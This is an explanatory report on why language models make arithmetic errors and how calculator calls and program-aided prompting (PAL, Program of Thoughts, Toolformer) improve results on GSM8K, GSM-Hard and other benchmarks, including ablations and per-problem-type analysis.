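# Language models that use calculators and code for mathematics: what program-aided and tool-augmented models achieve, and which problems they cannot help

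## Why language models make arithmetic mistakes

A language model can answer a mathematical question by working it out in text, or it can write a calculation or short program, have a computer run it, and use the result in its reply. Researchers began to work seriously on the second approach in 2022, when models could often plan the solution to a school problem and then get the multiplication wrong. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, note that commercial models now often use such tools for larger calculations. These tools correct multiplication errors but do not help when the model has misread the question.

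### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. These probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts a huge body of existing text well. The program has no built-in calculator, and it completes "7 + 5 =" with 12 because training has made 12 by far the most likely continuation.

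Language models may calculate answers to arithmetic problems rather than recall them. Bolton and colleagues review studies of models' internal workings, which found that models represent numbers as waves of different frequencies: the slow waves carry a number's approximate size, and the fast ones are used for exact remainders. Training therefore produces some procedure for arithmetic, but it differs from the one children learn at school and is not guaranteed to be exact.

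Users steer a model through the prompt, the text it has to continue. If the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, the model will usually answer in the same style. This technique, called few-shot prompting, does not change the model's parameters (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024, *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*).

Language models can solve many more word problems when the examples in their prompt show the steps as well as the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a model a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example that showed only a final answer, the model replied 27. After an example that spelled out the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes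 out in ordinary language before its answer, doing any arithmetic itself. With eight examples containing chains of thought in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B went from 17.9% to 56.9% correct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

Writing out intermediate steps helps because each result becomes part of the text that the next prediction depends on. Wei and colleagues tested whether longer answers help only by giving the model more computation. They had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same as without any reasoning. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. In 2022 the gain appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Current "reasoning" models write long chains of thought without any examples to copy.

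### Three jobs in one word problem

In one GSM8K problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the solver must work out how much money she has left. This involves three tasks.

- **Reading the quantities.** 23 is a starting sum in dollars, 5 is a number of bagels, and 3 is the price of one.
- **Choosing the operations.** Multiply the number of bagels by the price, then subtract the product from the starting sum.
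- **Calculating.** 5 × 3 = 15, and 23 − 15 = 8.

A computer can do the calculation once the model has written the problem as 23 − 5 × 3, which has only one value. The model still has to read the problem and choose the operations, because those steps depend on what the English sentences mean. If the model had written 23 − 5 − 3, the computer would have correctly returned 15, which is the wrong answer to the problem.

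*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also separates computation from reasoning and language understanding. It counts more than school arithmetic as computation, including solving a cubic equation that the model has set up or repeating a step many times in a loop. In program-aided prompting, the model writes a program to do this computation.

A model can choose the wrong calculation and still do the arithmetic correctly. Wei and colleagues report a problem in which Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. A smaller PaLM model, with 62 billion parameters, multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 pieces. The multiplication is correct, but the wire is 48 inches long, so the answer should be 8. A calculator would not have prevented this error, because it would also give 24 for 4 × 6.

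Scores on word problems do not show whether a model failed at understanding the language, planning the solution or doing the computation. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, a 2026 paper, makes this criticism of GSM8K, which marks each answer only as right or wrong. To separate these causes, researchers have to read the models' answers or change the questions.

Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA 137B, a Google model. Of these, 46% were nearly right except for a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had serious faults of understanding or coherence. Arithmetic mistakes alone can therefore explain at most 46% of these failures, and probably much less.

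*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) replaced one number in each GSM8K problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits and left the rest of the problem unchanged. With chain of thought, OpenAI's Codex model solved 65.6% of the original problems but only 23.1% of the altered ones. In 16 of 25 pairs of solutions to the original and altered versions of a problem, the written reasoning was almost the same. The model planned its solutions as before but got the arithmetic wrong. The original GSM8K hardly shows this weakness because half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8.

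### Why the calculating fails

Written addition runs from right to left, because each column may carry into the column on its left, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. Changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the sum. For example, 3,456 + 6,543 is 9,999, but 3,456 + 6,544 is 10,000. A model that answers immediately must choose the first digit, 9 or 1, before it has written anything about the columns that determine it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists this mismatch in direction as one of the structural causes of poor arithmetic.

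Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and even at 20 digits most of the models made a noticeable share of errors. Most of the wrong answers fitted one of two patterns. In a misalignment, the model adds as though one number were shifted by one or more digits. In a close carry error, a column adds up to exactly 9 and the model carries anyway, or to exactly 10 and it fails to carry. Together, these patterns accounted for 92.4% of the errors made by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.

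The way numbers are split into tokens contributes to misalignment errors. GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits, counted from the left, with one or two digits left over at the end if the length is not a multiple of three. It was more accurate when no digits were left over. This does not establish that grouping digits is itself the problem, since models that process one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall.

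Another reason is that long numbers are scarce in the training text, where, as Ni points out, small whole numbers, round numbers and common dates dominate. There are 90 quintillion different 20-digit numbers, so almost none of the possible sums of two of them appear in any model's training text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that frequency matters, based on counts of every number in the training text of GPT-J-6B, a small open model. The model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which appears less often. Its multiplication accuracy was more than 70 points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. All of these numbers were below 100, and even the "rare" ones appeared millions of times. This is a correlation in an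 old model, but it would be hard to explain if the model had learned multiplication as a general rule.

Errors also compound. Chen and colleagues give the case of a calculation with 50 additions, each of which the model gets right 90% of the time. If one slip spoils the result, the chance of a correct answer is 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

When a calculation has many steps, a small gain in accuracy on each step greatly improves the chance of getting the whole calculation right. With 99% accuracy per addition, a model has about a 60% chance of getting 50 additions all correct, and with 99.9% it has about a 95% chance. It needs about 99.8% accuracy per addition to get all 50 correct nine times out of ten.

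The formula assumes that slips are independent and that the model never corrects one. Bie and colleagues tested the independence within single sums. They selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of those carries a model got through before its first carry error. The results were close to what independent coin flips would produce. The match was very close for Google's Gemma 3 27B and looser for some other models, which were less likely to slip on the last close carry. The assumption that a model never corrects a slip is weaker for current models, since they can check and redo steps in a long chain of thought.

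### How well current models calculate without tools

The best models of 2025 and 2026 calculate far better than those of 2022 if they can write out their working. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5's lowest and highest reasoning settings on problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The model was told not to use a calculator or Python.

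| Task | Exact answers, minimal reasoning | Exact answers, maximal reasoning | Average tokens, minimal / maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 21 / 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 21 / 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 22 / 16,165 |
| Standard deviation of 2 to 5 numbers | 3.8% | 34.4% | 21 / 19,709 |

Kreitner and colleagues could not see inside OpenAI's service, so they treat the figures as an upper bound in case the model used a tool anyway. The good scores took many tokens, nearly 9,000 for one multiplication, and still only about a third of the standard deviations were exact.

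More recently, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave current models 220 problems on 31 October 2026. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The description of the setup mentions no tools. With reasoning set high, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits, which hardly any real question contains. Each model had one try per problem, so the difference between 217 and 216 is not meaningful.

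GPT-6.1 Sol got the 1,000-digit sums right 19 times out of 20. If its errors are independent, that is roughly one error in 20,000 columns, compared with one in ten in Chen and colleagues' illustration. The wrong answers still give no sign that they are wrong. Those from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and in the same form as the right ones, with between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

Smaller models, and models that must answer immediately, still have much of the earlier weakness at arithmetic. Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems, none larger than a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and did not let them write out any steps. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 61% and fell as problems required more carries. When one of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Readers can easily miss a wrong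 digit in the middle of an answer that is about the right size.

### Tests and measures

GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school problems that people wrote for the purpose. It was hard for models in 2022. Ni puts the best models above 95% on it, which leaves little room to measure anything, and researchers have moved to harder tests:

- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
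- **Omni-MATH** collects 4,428 competition problems, up to the level of international olympiads.
- **FrontierMath**, from the research group Epoch AI, holds original and mostly unpublished problems by mathematicians, ranging up to research level, with answers that software can check.
- **Humanity's Last Exam**, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects. Mathematics is the largest of them.

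The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model gets right with a single answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The two scores can differ widely. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem, independently on each try, has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 94%. The higher score is useful only if someone can identify a correct answer among the eight. When nobody can, a common substitute is majority voting, which samples many answers to one question and keeps the most frequent.

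This report gives differences between scores in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points, though the model solves a quarter more problems.

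## From calculator calls to whole programs

A language model can plan a solution correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. In 2021, OpenAI researchers addressed this with a calculator that fills in results while the model writes its solution in ordinary language. Later tests of a similar calculator found only small gains. In late 2022, two research groups had the model write its whole solution as a program for a computer to run.

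### The calculator in GSM8K

The training solutions in GSM8K carry marks that set off a calculator. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) gives the example of Natalia, who sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The first line of the solution is:

`Natalia sold 48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24 clips in May.`

The double angle brackets hold a calculation and its result. The 24 after them is part of the sentence, which reads as ordinary English if the brackets and their contents are removed.

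Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these solutions, which means that they continued the models' training on a small, specialised set of texts. During this training the marks are text like any other, so the model learns to write them where a calculation comes up. The calculator itself comes in only when the model answers a new question:

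1. The model writes `<<48/2=`.
2. Software recognises the pattern, passes 48/2 to Python and gets 24.
3. The software puts 24 into the text in place of whatever the model would have written.
4. The model carries on, with the correct 24 now part of the text it continues.

If the expression causes an error or takes too long to evaluate, the model writes the number itself. This use of a calculator is an early form of tool call, in which software recognises part of the model's output as a request, carries it out, and inserts the result into the text.

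People wrote the solutions in GSM8K, but hand-coded rules and a fine-tuned language model added the marks that trigger the calculator. This process rarely produced a wrong mark, but it often missed lines that could have had one. A model that imitates these solutions will therefore leave some of its own calculations unmarked, and the calculator will not run on them.

The calculator also depends on written steps, because it needs an expression to evaluate. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. That drop reflects the loss of both the calculator and the written reasoning.

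Some of the sample solutions that Cobbe and colleagues published are wrong even though every calculation marked for the calculator is right. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A model with 175 billion parameters correctly reached 5x = 100, then wrote that x is 25, marked as `<<25=25>>`. The model had done the division itself, incorrectly, instead of writing it as an expression, so the calculator only evaluated 25 and returned 25.

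Another problem is to find how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms a day each. The same model calculated 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21 and added them to get 56. The arithmetic is correct, but the model counted only one dog of each breed. The right answer is 147 kilograms.

### Teaching a model when to call a calculator

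Annotated solutions like those in GSM8K are expensive to make. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model annotate ordinary web text instead. They started with GPT-J, the small open model that multiplied by 24 much better than by 23, and gave it access to a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system, a translation system and a calendar.

In this format, a calculator call comes just before the number it helps to predict. For example, in a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, the call `Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29` comes right before "29%". Schick and colleagues produced their training texts in four steps.

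1. **Propose calls.** A prompt with a few examples leads GPT-J to insert calls into a text. Software finds the places where the model gives a high probability to the mark that opens a call, and samples several possible calls at each.
2. **Run them.** The calculator handles addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and rounds to two decimal places.
3. **Filter them.** A call stays only if its result makes the following text easier to predict.
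4. **Train.** GPT-J is fine-tuned on the same texts with the surviving calls in place.

The filter relies on the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. For a call at a given place in a text, it is

L(z) = −Σ wₜ · log p(token t | z, the text before it)

Here t counts the tokens after the call, starting from 0, and z is the extra information that the model receives in front of the text. The weights wₜ are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens and zero after that, so a result has to be useful almost immediately. The benefit of a call is then

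benefit = min(L(no call), L(call without its result)) − L(call with its result)

and the call survives if the benefit reaches a chosen threshold. With natural logarithms, a benefit of 1 means that the result made the next few tokens about 2.7 times as likely on average. The comparison includes a call without its result because the expression alone can be a hint. The sight of "400 / 1400" may tell the model that a percentage is coming, and the rule gives no credit for that.

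One surviving call comes from a passage about the temperature of Venus, which is 735 kelvin rather than the 499 the writer would expect. The call divides 735 by 499, returns 1.47, which is the next number in the text, and has a benefit of 1.59. A rejected call comes from a medical report in which 85 patients (23%) reached a hospital ward alive. It divides 85 by 23, returns a meaningless 3.70, and has a benefit of −0.02. The filter works without checking whether a calculation makes sense, because a senseless result rarely appears in the next few words.

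Useful calculator calls are rare too. Schick and colleagues considered only texts with at least three numbers for the calculator, yet more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calls. There were 994 examples with calculator calls that passed a threshold of 1, compared with 60,974 with Wikipedia searches. Web pages seldom print the result of a calculation right after the numbers used in it.

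Even so, the calls made a large difference on three collections of short school word problems. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer with calls switched off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |

Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9% of these problems. The test settings encouraged this, since the software started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens.

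The baseline was very weak because the models had no solved examples in their prompts and mostly answered immediately. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Codex scored 76.4% on SVAMP using chain of thought without any tools, more than twice Toolformer's score. Codex is a far larger model, so the comparison is loose, but a calculator clearly did not replace the ability to work through a problem.

Toolformer could make only one call per question. A single call can contain several operations, so one call could compute 23 − 5 × 3, the calculation for Olivia's bagels. It could not use the output of one call as the input of another, because step 1 samples each call independently and the training texts contain no chains of calls.

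### Correcting a chain of thought afterwards

A calculator can also correct the arithmetic in a finished solution, with no change to the model. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) describes software that goes through the text from the beginning, recalculates the left side of each equation, replaces the right side with the result, and carries the new number forward. If the model wrote "5 + 5 = 11" and then "11 * 2 = 22", the software changes the 11 to 10 in both places and the 22 to 20.

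Chen and colleagues report that a calculator of this kind, which Wei and colleagues had suggested, raised Codex's score on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, GPT-3's from 46.9% to 49.6%, and PaLM 540B's from 56.9% to 58.6%. The PaLM figures come from earlier work. The gain on SVAMP was at most 1.4 percentage points, and no model improved on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the procedure's rigidity, which makes it miss many calculations it should correct. It can correct only steps written as equations. If the model writes "half of the 46 are red, so that makes 24", there is no equation to recalculate. The procedure also cannot revise the words around a number. If the model gets 11 instead of 10 and then writes that one child has no partner because 11 is odd, the software can change the number but not the reasoning about the extra child.

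The calculator could also give only limited help. More than half of the LaMDA failures that Wei and colleagues read involved serious misunderstanding or incoherence, and the numbers in GSM8K are mostly small. Many AQuA algebra questions contain an unknown, and a plain calculator cannot evaluate the left side of an equation such as 5x = 100. The model still has to rearrange the equation first.

A calculator can help more if the model receives each result before it writes the next step. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Their model can send an expression to a calculator while reasoning, and software inserts the value before the model continues. On 1,024 new puzzles, pass@1 was 26.4% without the calculator and 35.8% with it. After further training that rewarded correct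 answers, pass@1 was 50.6% without the calculator and 56.6% with it.

Some of that gain probably came from the better solutions used to train the version with the calculator. To teach the model to make calculator calls, Xu and Wang took training solutions that contained mistakes, corrected the faulty step, and had a model write a new ending that reached a right answer. Countdown is also close to an ideal case for a calculator, since solving it largely consists of trying out calculations.

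### PAL and Program of Thoughts

In program-aided prompting, the model writes the whole solution as a program, so no equations have to be extracted from finished text. Gao and colleagues published PAL shortly before Chen and colleagues published Program of Thoughts (PoT). The two methods are nearly the same, and both use few-shot prompts with programs where earlier prompts had chains of thought.

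PAL answers a word problem in four steps.

1. Someone writes a prompt that contains a few word problems, each followed by a short Python program that solves it.
2. The new problem goes at the end of the prompt, and the model continues in the same style by writing a program for it.
3. A code interpreter runs the program. This is software, usually Python in a closed-off environment, that executes code a model has written and returns the output.
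4. The value that the program computes is the answer.

One example in the prompt asks how much money Olivia has left from $23 after she buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23 as `money_initial`, 5 as `bagels` and 3 as `bagel_cost`, multiplies the last two, and subtracts the product from the first. The answer, 8, appears nowhere in the prompt. The examples set up calculations without carrying them out, so the model learns to imitate the translation of a question in ordinary language into a program.

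The interpreter runs only once, after the model has finished writing the program, and does not return the result to the model, so the model cannot use it to correct a wrong program. Gao and colleagues note that one could run the program piece by piece and return each result to the model, but they chose a single run for simplicity.

Gao and colleagues introduce PAL with a bakery that baked 200 loaves, sold 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and took back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. How many loaves did it have left? A program in PAL's style would be:

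```python
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + loaves_returned
```

Python computes the correct answer, 74. With chain of thought, the model added 93 and 39 to get 132, then wrote 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 as its answer.

Both of those calculations are arithmetically correct. The mistake is the minus sign in front of the 6, since the returned loaves add to the bakery's stock. Python would also return 62 if the last line of the program had that minus sign, so the example doesn't show a benefit from running the code. At most it suggests that the model chooses its operations better when it writes a program, and a single problem is very little evidence for that.

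Another of PAL's examples divides the work more cleanly between the model and Python. The question lists two potatoes, two onions, a cauliflower, a cabbage and a lettuce along with some tables, a chair and three fridges, and asks for the number of vegetables. The model writes a program that lists only the vegetables and their quantities, and Python adds them up to get 7. The model has to leave out the other items itself, because Python has no information about which items are vegetables. On questions of this type, Codex scored 73.0% with chain of thought and 96.7% with PAL.

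### Equations, and answers that need more work

Chen and colleagues made more use of what Python can do beyond arithmetic. Their programs can call SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which solves equations with unknowns in them. One of their examples leads to a cubic equation for an interest rate. In it, $20,000 earns $1,000 more over three years at compound interest than at simple interest:

20,000(1 + x)³ − 20,000 − 3 × 20,000x = 1,000

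Codex could not solve this interest-rate problem in text. When it writes a program instead, the model declares the interest rate as an unknown, x, writes one expression for the sum with compound interest and another for the sum with simple interest, and passes the equation to SymPy's solver. The equation has three solutions, roughly 0.126, −0.132 and −2.994. Only the first, about 12.6%, can be the bank's interest rate, so choosing the right solution still requires knowing what x stands for.

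PoT also works from an instruction alone, without any solved examples. In this version, the model tended to write its reasoning in plain English as comments, which start with a # sign and which Python ignores, instead of writing code. Chen and colleagues made the # sign slightly less probable at every step, which improved the results considerably. Programs written without examples then solved 57.0% of GSM8K. Chen and colleagues compare this with 40.5% for GPT-3 with chain of thought, but their programs seem to have come from Codex, so the difference may partly reflect the model.

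Some questions need another step after the program runs. A program may find that two trains that set off at 11 a.m. meet after 2.05 hours, while the question asks for the time on the clock. The model then has to add two hours and three minutes to 11 a.m. to get 1:03 p.m. For such questions, Chen and colleagues add the program's output to the question and have the model finish in ordinary language. They needed this stage only for AQuA, where the model also has to pick one of the printed options.

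Running code written by a model carries a risk that using a calculator does not, because a program could, for instance, delete files. Chen and colleagues blocked their programs from loading any modules outside a fixed set. They say this blunt restriction is fine for mathematics questions but could hinder other tasks.

### Results with the models of 2022 and 2023

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with one answer per question. FinQA consists of questions about financial reports, which the model answers from a table and accompanying text.

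| Method and model | Test | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, Codex | GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| PAL, Codex | SVAMP | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| PoT, Codex | GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| PoT, Codex | AQuA | 45.3 | 54.1 |
| PoT, Codex | FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| PoT, GPT-4 | GSM8K | 92.0 | 97.2 |
| PoT, GPT-4 | AQuA | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| PoT, GPT-4 | FinQA | 58.2 | 74.0 |

The two groups report different chain-of-thought scores for the same model on GSM8K, probably because they used different examples in their prompts. PAL's gain of 6.4 points is much larger than the variation from reordering the examples. Across three orders, the standard deviation was 1.1 points for chain of thought and 0.2 for PAL.

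In Chen and colleagues' tests with Codex, programs raised the GSM8K score by 8.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the added calculator. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than correcting written equations. Some of that remainder may still come from better arithmetic, since an interpreter performs every calculation in a program, while the calculator missed many in the text.

The gain on FinQA is much larger, at 24.1 points. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the size of the numbers, which are often in the millions. They accepted chain-of-thought answers within 0.1% of the correct one, so small errors in the last digits do not explain the gap.

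OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) got 8.0% of GSM8K questions wrong without tools and 2.8% wrong when it wrote programs. Programs brought a bigger improvement on FinQA, but GPT-4 still got 26% of the questions wrong. Since the programs did the arithmetic exactly, these errors probably came from taking the wrong figure from the table or using the wrong formula.

Writing programs did not improve every model's accuracy. Gao and colleagues report that Google's researchers had tried Python programs with PaLM before PAL and got lower accuracy on GSM8K than with chain of thought. In *MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT scored 80.8% on GSM8K without a tool and 78.6% with PAL, but on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, PAL raised its score from 35.5% to 38.7%. A model that rarely makes arithmetic mistakes with small numbers gains little from Python on school problems, and it can still get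 a question wrong by writing an incorrect program.

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats PAL and PoT as the start of a line of work in which models reason by writing code. Later systems had models write programs that call image-recognition software, control robots or pass a problem to a logic solver.

### GSM-Hard and its senseless questions

Gao and colleagues built GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with one large random number in each problem, to test how models handle large numbers. With chain of thought, Codex scored 65.6% on GSM8K but 23.1% on GSM-Hard. With PAL, it scored 61.2% on GSM-Hard. The paper's text gives slightly different GSM-Hard figures, 20.1% for chain of thought and 61.5% for PAL, but the gap is about 40 points either way. In a separate comparison, using solved examples with large numbers raised the chain-of-thought score only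 from 23.3% to 23.8%.

One of the altered problems asks for the price of a bag after a 5% discount, with the original price changed from $140 to about $3,921,772. The model used the same method as before, taking 95% of the price, but its answer was $3,730,654 instead of about $3,725,683. Python would have avoided this error of about 0.13% by doing the multiplication exactly.

PAL's accuracy also fell, from 72.0% to 61.2%. Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as exactly as single digits, so the interpreter cannot have caused this 11-point drop. Either the model wrote worse programs when the numbers looked strange, or something was wrong with the questions or their official answers. The same problems would have affected chain of thought. If they also lowered its accuracy by about 11 points, arithmetic explains roughly three quarters of its 42-point fall.

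The official answers give some reason for caution because Gao and colleagues produced most of them with PAL's own programs. Working out all 1,319 new answers by hand would have taken too long. PAL's programs had solved 71% of the original problems, and for these they put the new number into the program and ran it again. For the rest, they sampled more programs until one solved the original problem, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand.

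A program can reach the right answer to the original problem by luck, though, and give a wrong one when the number changes. PAL might then write much the same program in the test and get credit for the same wrong answer, while a correct chain of thought would be marked wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a right answer does not guarantee a right program, but all 25 programs they checked by hand were correct. Such cases are therefore probably uncommon, although a sample of 25 could easily miss a fault that affects a few percent of the set.

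The random numbers also turned some problems into nonsense. In one original problem, a bumper car rink has 75 cars: 12 red, two fewer green than red, three times as many blue as green, and the rest yellow. The answer is 23 yellow cars. In the altered version, the rink has 9,318,738 red cars but still only 75 cars in total. With chain of thought, Codex answered that there were −55,828,829 yellow cars, which is wrong even as arithmetic, since the correct result is −46,593,607.

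Liao and colleagues criticise GSM-Hard for questions such as one whose official solution, a program, ends with a negative number of cups. One model trained to write code computed the negative number, then dropped the minus sign in its reply without comment. Their own model, which mixes text with code, replied that a negative number of cups is impossible. That is the most sensible of the three answers, but it would get no credit on a test that compares only final numbers.

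GSM-Hard is still good evidence that models of 2022 could not calculate with large numbers, because many of its questions still make sense with large numbers and the 40-point gap is far too wide for a faulty answer key to explain. But it is a poor measure of whether a model understands a question, because a high score comes partly from carrying out calculations that make no sense.

### Which problems gained most

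Chen and colleagues sorted the questions in AQuA by type to see where programs helped. Programs outperformed chain of thought most on linear and polynomial equations, problems that repeat a step many times, symbolic problems and combinatorics (counting possible arrangements). The two methods performed about equally on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry. AQuA's test set has only 253 questions, divided here among eight types, so small differences between types mean little.

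Programs were meant to fix unreliable arithmetic, but they brought no gain on plain arithmetic questions. These questions are multiple-choice, so a slightly wrong result may still be closest to the right option. The correcting calculator had also added nothing on AQuA, while whole programs added 8.8 points. On this test, Codex mainly had trouble solving for an unknown or repeating a step many times without error, and a program can do this work with SymPy or a loop of two or three lines.

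In geometry and probability problems, more of the difficulty is in deciding what to calculate. For example, the chance of drawing two red balls from a bag of three red and two blue ones is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10 if the first ball is not put back, and 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25 if it is. Either product is easy to compute without a program, and a program helps only if the model has first worked out which case the question describes.

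## Why running the program helps

In program-aided prompting, the model writes its solution in Python instead of English, and a computer does the calculating. Either change could raise accuracy on its own. To separate their effects, researchers have run ablations, experiments in which they remove or alter one part of a method and measure how much the results change. They have also tried to prove that a model with a code interpreter can solve problems that the same model could not solve in text.

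### When the model has to run its own program

Gao and colleagues had Codex write a program for each GSM8K problem and then predict the program's output. Codex got 23.2% of the problems right this way, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the programs. It scored 19.7% when it answered without any reasoning, so writing a program helped very little unless Python ran it.

This comparison is harsh because the prompt omitted intermediate results. In one example, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The program stores the three quantities, adds the parents' toys together, and adds that sum to the first five. The next line is `ans = 9`, without any statement that the parents gave four toys in total. A model that imitates this example has to work out the program's answer in one step, whereas in a chain of thought it would write down each result and use it in the next step.

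*Chain of Code* (2023) describes ScratchPad, a 2021 method in which the model keeps track of a program's intermediate values while working out the program's output.

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (2026), Tong, Feng and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They gave six models 40 kinds of task with checkable answers, including long arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and optimisation. The models answered each problem in two ways, and Python supplied a third answer:

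- **Text only.** The model reasons in ordinary language and may not write code.
- **Simulated code.** The model writes a program, reasons through it in text, and gives an answer.
- **Executed code.** Python runs the program that the model wrote for the simulation.

Accuracy was 17.2% when the model reasoned in text only, 17.4% when it wrote code and simulated running it, and 48.8% when Python ran the code. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error, so writing the solution as a program did not measurably improve accuracy unless Python ran it.

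Tong and colleagues also counted how often the simulated and executed answers disagreed. In 33.1% of cases Python got the right answer and the model's simulation did not. In 1.6% of cases the simulation was right although the program crashed or gave a wrong result. The gain from running the program is the difference between these two shares:

33.1 − 1.6 = 31.5 percentage points.

These figures also imply that when a program was correct, the model still got its output wrong about two times in three.

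A gain of this size would be unlikely on school word problems such as those in GSM8K, because the 40 tasks all suit a computer and demand far more calculation. The six models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest available, although Tong and colleagues report that the results generally held for stronger models on a subset of the tasks. Even with Python, slightly more than half of the programs failed to produce the right answer.

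### Steps and names in the program

Exact arithmetic does not help much if the program is poor, so accuracy also depends on how well the model translates a question in ordinary language into a program. The table shows how Codex did on GSM8K when Gao and colleagues changed what it had to write.

| What Codex writes | What does the calculating | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | Codex | 19.7 |
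| A program, then the answer straight away | Codex | 23.2 |
| A single expression | Python | 47.8 |
| A program with meaningless variable names | Python | 59.0 |
| A chain of thought | Codex | 65.6 |
| A program with steps and meaningful names | Python | 72.0 |

For Shawn's toys, the single expression is `5 + 2 + 2`. Python evaluates such expressions perfectly, but Codex did much worse writing them than using a chain of thought and its own arithmetic. On these problems, writing out the steps helped more than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same drop for PoT, from 71.6% to 45.8%, when the model had to write one equation. On the simpler problems in SVAMP, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 81.9%.

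Replacing PAL's descriptive variable names with single letters also cut its accuracy from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% that chain of thought scored in the same comparison. In the program for Olivia's bagels, for example, `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` becomes `d = b * c`. Python computes 15 in both cases, so the names can affect only how well the model writes the program. When Gao and colleagues kept the letters but added comments such as "number of bagels bought", accuracy rose to 69.0%.

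Chen and colleagues found that using letters as variable names lowered PoT's accuracy from 71.6% to 60.2% on GSM8K, but only from 85.2% to 83.8% on SVAMP. They note that the loss is larger on questions with more variables. This is likely because having more letters makes it harder for the model to match each one to what it stands for.

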